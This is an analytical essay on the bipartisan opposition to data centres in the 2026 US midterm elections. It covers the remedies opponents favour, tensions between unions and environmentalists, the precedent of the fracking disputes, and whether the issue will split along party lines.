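In some races both candidates favoured limits on data centres, so voters had little chance to choose between supporting and opposing the industry. David Crowley, Wisconsin's new governor, opposed any moratorium at first. Under pressure from his Republican opponent, he decided to support one and also promised to abolish the state's sales tax exemption for data centres. In Michigan, the Republican nominee for the Senate, Mike Rogers, had backed a one-year moratorium by August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026). He lost to Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who also wanted limits.

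Nobody seems to have compared the votes for a ban on data centres with the votes for each candidate in the same Ohio precincts. This would show how many people voted for both the ban and Husted. Judging by the CBS exit polls, a great many did.

The election results matter for policy regardless of what caused them. Data Center Watch found that 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 of them supported bans or moratoriums. Ruddock said the industry's super PACs had "little to show" for the millions they spent.

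### What opponents want instead

Twenty of those 34 winning governors, then, want tighter rules but not a pause. The opposition as a whole divides in a similar way.

| Remedy | Some of its supporters | Who would still be unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| National moratorium | Bernie Sanders | Towns that want a data centre, and the building trades |
| State moratorium | Bottoms, Pingree, Crowley | Amy Kremer of HumansFirst, and the building trades |
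| Local control | Conserve Ohio, the Nebraska Sierra Club's Ken Winston | People whose bills rise because of a data centre elsewhere |
| Protection for ratepayers only | Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal, Ron DeSantis | Neighbours worried about land, water or noise |
| Public ownership of power | Many democratic socialists | Most Republicans, and the same neighbours |

Some of the opponents' demands are compatible. For example, a state can let counties refuse data centres and also make any that are built pay for their own power. This combination would probably satisfy more opponents than any other, because they could support it without taking a position on AI or capitalism.

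Local control and a national moratorium partly conflict. If a county has the right to refuse a data centre, it presumably has the right to accept one, and some want to. Under Sanders's plan, the community in southern Georgia that had lost 70 per cent of its tax base would lose the data centre revenue replacing it. A Nebraska farmer who objects to outsiders deciding what happens to his county might also object to Congress deciding, even if he agrees with the decision.

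Local control also can't do much about electricity prices, because data centres elsewhere in the region can raise them. Ratepayer protections don't restrict where developers build, so a developer could meet every condition and still put 11 buildings beside somebody's house.

Public ownership appeals to the left because a private utility usually earns a regulated return on what it builds, which gives it a reason to welcome very large customers. A public utility has no shareholders to reward. But every electricity customer in Nebraska already gets power from a public or co-operative utility, and the people of Murdock still filled a firehouse to argue about data centres. Public ownership might change who profits from a data centre, but it does not make farmland less attractive to developers.

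Democrats disagree among themselves too. In June Sanders proposed a 50 per cent tax on AI companies' stock to start a fund that would give Americans a share of the industry, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Most of the party's candidates wanted smaller steps, such as making data centres pay for their electricity and reveal their plans. El-Sayed worried about leaving policymaking to "folks who don't want to impose any limitations". By the end of his campaign he supported a local moratorium in Ypsilanti Township and federal regulation of the industry.

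The terms of a federal moratorium bill, as S&P Global (2026) described them in May, show how the opposition could split. The bill would give local people a vote on each project, end taxpayer subsidies and practically eliminate NDAs. Many Republican opponents would support all three measures. The bill would also require the government to review AI products before their release, share the wealth from AI and prevent job losses. A conservative homeowner who only wants to keep a data centre out of the area might reasonably see these requirements as unrelated.

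### Congress, the president and local bans

Neither house of Congress seems to have held a recorded vote on a data-centre moratorium, so no roll call shows how far the parties agree. The closest is the Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 to remove a ban on state and local AI regulation.

Some of the sharpest state-level disagreements have been within one party. Florida's Republican House and Senate split over NDAs, and Maine's Democratic governor vetoed a bill passed by the state's Democratic legislature. Data Center Watch counted moratorium proposals in 14 states in early 2026, from members of both parties.

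Congress could try to override local bans. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 already stops local governments from refusing a phone mast because of health fears about radio waves. A similar law on data centres could leave zoning to local governments but bar them from rejecting a project for certain reasons.

The federal government has been wary of going that far. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump asked officials to draft a national law to replace them, but told them not to override state laws on data-centre infrastructure except through general permitting reforms. He remains critical of the opposition, though. Lumetta's *Data Center Backlash Becomes September Surprise* quotes a post in which he said communities should reject data centres only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor".

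The midterms make a federal override of state rules less likely, because it would now need votes from Democrats who campaigned against data centres. A national moratorium is still unlikely, because Trump could veto it and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to overrule him. For the next two years, the important decisions will mostly be in the states.

### Unions and environmentalists

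In November, Democrats won control of the governorship and both legislative chambers in Wisconsin, Minnesota, Pennsylvania, Nevada and Michigan. Until then, they could promise environmental groups a crackdown on data centres and also promise building workers more jobs. They will now have to decide on actual bills.

Unions will press them from the other direction. Five building-trades unions have joined OpenAI and the industry's investors in an alliance against moratoriums, and Pennsylvania is one of the states where the alliance planned to start. The federal bill that S&P Global described would require union labour on data centres in an attempt to keep these unions' support, but that guarantee doesn't help electricians while a moratorium stops the work.

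Regulation without a moratorium is easier for both unions and environmental groups to accept. Crowley is considering rules that would make developers disclose their water and energy use, show that they have the community's support, and cover the cost of their power. Unions could accept all of these, and environmental groups might too, particularly if the power were clean. Climate Power's polling found far more support for data centres that run on clean energy, which suggests that some opponents would change sides if developers built enough solar and wind, though Ashburn residents who live near a noisy data centre would not.

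Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told the Associated Press that the industry expected winners to keep their promises, but warned of "real world consequences", such as lost tax revenue. Governors who inherit a tight budget may find the warning more persuasive than they did as candidates.

### The precedent of fracking

Americans had a similar fight over fracking (hydraulic fracturing), which forces water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure to release oil and gas. Fracking spread quickly in the late 2000s, often in conservative rural areas, and brought lorries, noise and heavy water use. Some landowners received large payments, but some of their neighbours were unhappy.

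In New York State, well over 100 towns passed bans or moratoriums on fracking, and in 2014 the state's highest court ruled that towns could use zoning to keep drillers out. In Pennsylvania, townships in Republican areas joined a lawsuit against a state law that limited their power over drilling, and won in 2013. Denton, Texas, which was in a reliably Republican county at the time, voted to ban fracking in November 2014 by about 59 per cent to 41.

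Within six months, the Texas legislature passed a law that stopped cities from banning fracking. Greg Abbott signed it in May 2015, and Denton repealed its ban. Colorado's supreme court struck down two local limits the next year. New York, under a Democratic governor, had meanwhile banned fracking statewide. Residents in both parties had made much the same complaints, but the outcome depended mainly on who ran their state.

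National opinion had also split by then. In a Gallup poll of March 2015, Americans were evenly divided on fracking, with about two-thirds of Republicans and about a quarter of Democrats in favour. Politicians had tied it to larger arguments about climate change and energy independence. Most Republicans who disliked a drilling rig near their home were unwilling to oppose it, because that meant disagreeing with their party about energy in general.

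The disputes over fracking and data centres both began with water, noise and land. Both set farmers who could sell against farmers who could not, and both divided building unions from environmentalists. Republican leaders promoted fracking as a matter of national strength, much as Trump now promotes data centres as a way to beat China. In Marquette's Wisconsin polls, the gap between the parties on data centres widened quickly, which looks like the beginning of the same partisan split.

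But data centres differ from fracking in three important ways. Many landowners above a gas field could receive royalties for years, while a data centre developer usually pays a few land sellers once. Fracking helped to lower gas prices even for people who lived far from a well, whereas data centres have raised power prices for millions of people in the PJM region, which gives even distant voters a reason to object. And Republican voters as a group never turned against fracking, but most polls in 2026 found that a majority of Republicans opposed a local data centre, well after the president had come out in favour of data centres.

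The last difference is the most important, but the polls on the two issues aren't directly comparable. Pollsters usually asked about fracking in general, while most data-centre polls are about having one nearby. When Change Research asked Republicans about building data centres across the country, around half were in favour. That is still less than the support for fracking, but the gap is smaller than in the local polls.

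The fracking case is therefore a better guide to what state governments might do than to what voters will think. Residents passed the Ohio charters by large margins, but the charters are only about as secure as Denton's ban was, because a state legislature that wanted to help the industry might try to override them.

### Realignment, or back to party lines?

Some observers think the opposition has already changed American politics. Data Center Watch says communities now have a "playbook" they can copy from one another. In September Desjardins and Anderson, reporting for public television, said the issue of data centres seemed to unite voters who disagreed about much else. Liberty Nation went further, claiming that voters were abandoning party loyalty over data centres. Its example from Festus supports this claim locally, but in November most Republicans who opposed data centres stayed loyal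 to their party.

Brookings, the Washington think tank, argued before the election that data centres were becoming a proxy for larger debates about inequality and technology companies. It predicted that defeats for prominent backers of data centres could encourage other politicians to support moratoriums. That has partly happened, as a dozen incoming or returning governors favour a ban or a pause. If data centres are a proxy, the alliance may be less stable than it looks, because the left and right disagree about inequality.

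Many partisans on both sides expect one party to claim the issue. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026), in the left-leaning Intercept, treats the midterms as a revolt against "tech oligarchs". The New Republic also sees an opening for Democrats, but notes that majorities in both parties think the government has regulated AI too little. Daniel Horowitz, a columnist for the conservative Blaze, wants Republicans to compete. He complains that the party of property rights and community values is "getting lapped" and cannot win without joining the fight.

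Horowitz's advice may be the best hope for keeping the opposition bipartisan. If Republican politicians follow their voters, the parties will compete over who is tougher on data centres, as they did in Wisconsin. If they follow Trump, Republican voters will hear for two years that data centres are patriotic and that their opponents are socialists. Some would come to agree, as some seem to have done on fracking. Democrats' success in November makes following Trump more tempting, because a Republican can now oppose a moratorium simply by opposing a Democratic governor.

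National politics on data centres seems more likely than not to return to party lines, but local opposition could remain bipartisan. The parties have disagreed about fracking for more than a decade, yet people in both still object to drilling near schools. A Republican in Urbana could come to support data centres in general without wanting to repeal the ban there.
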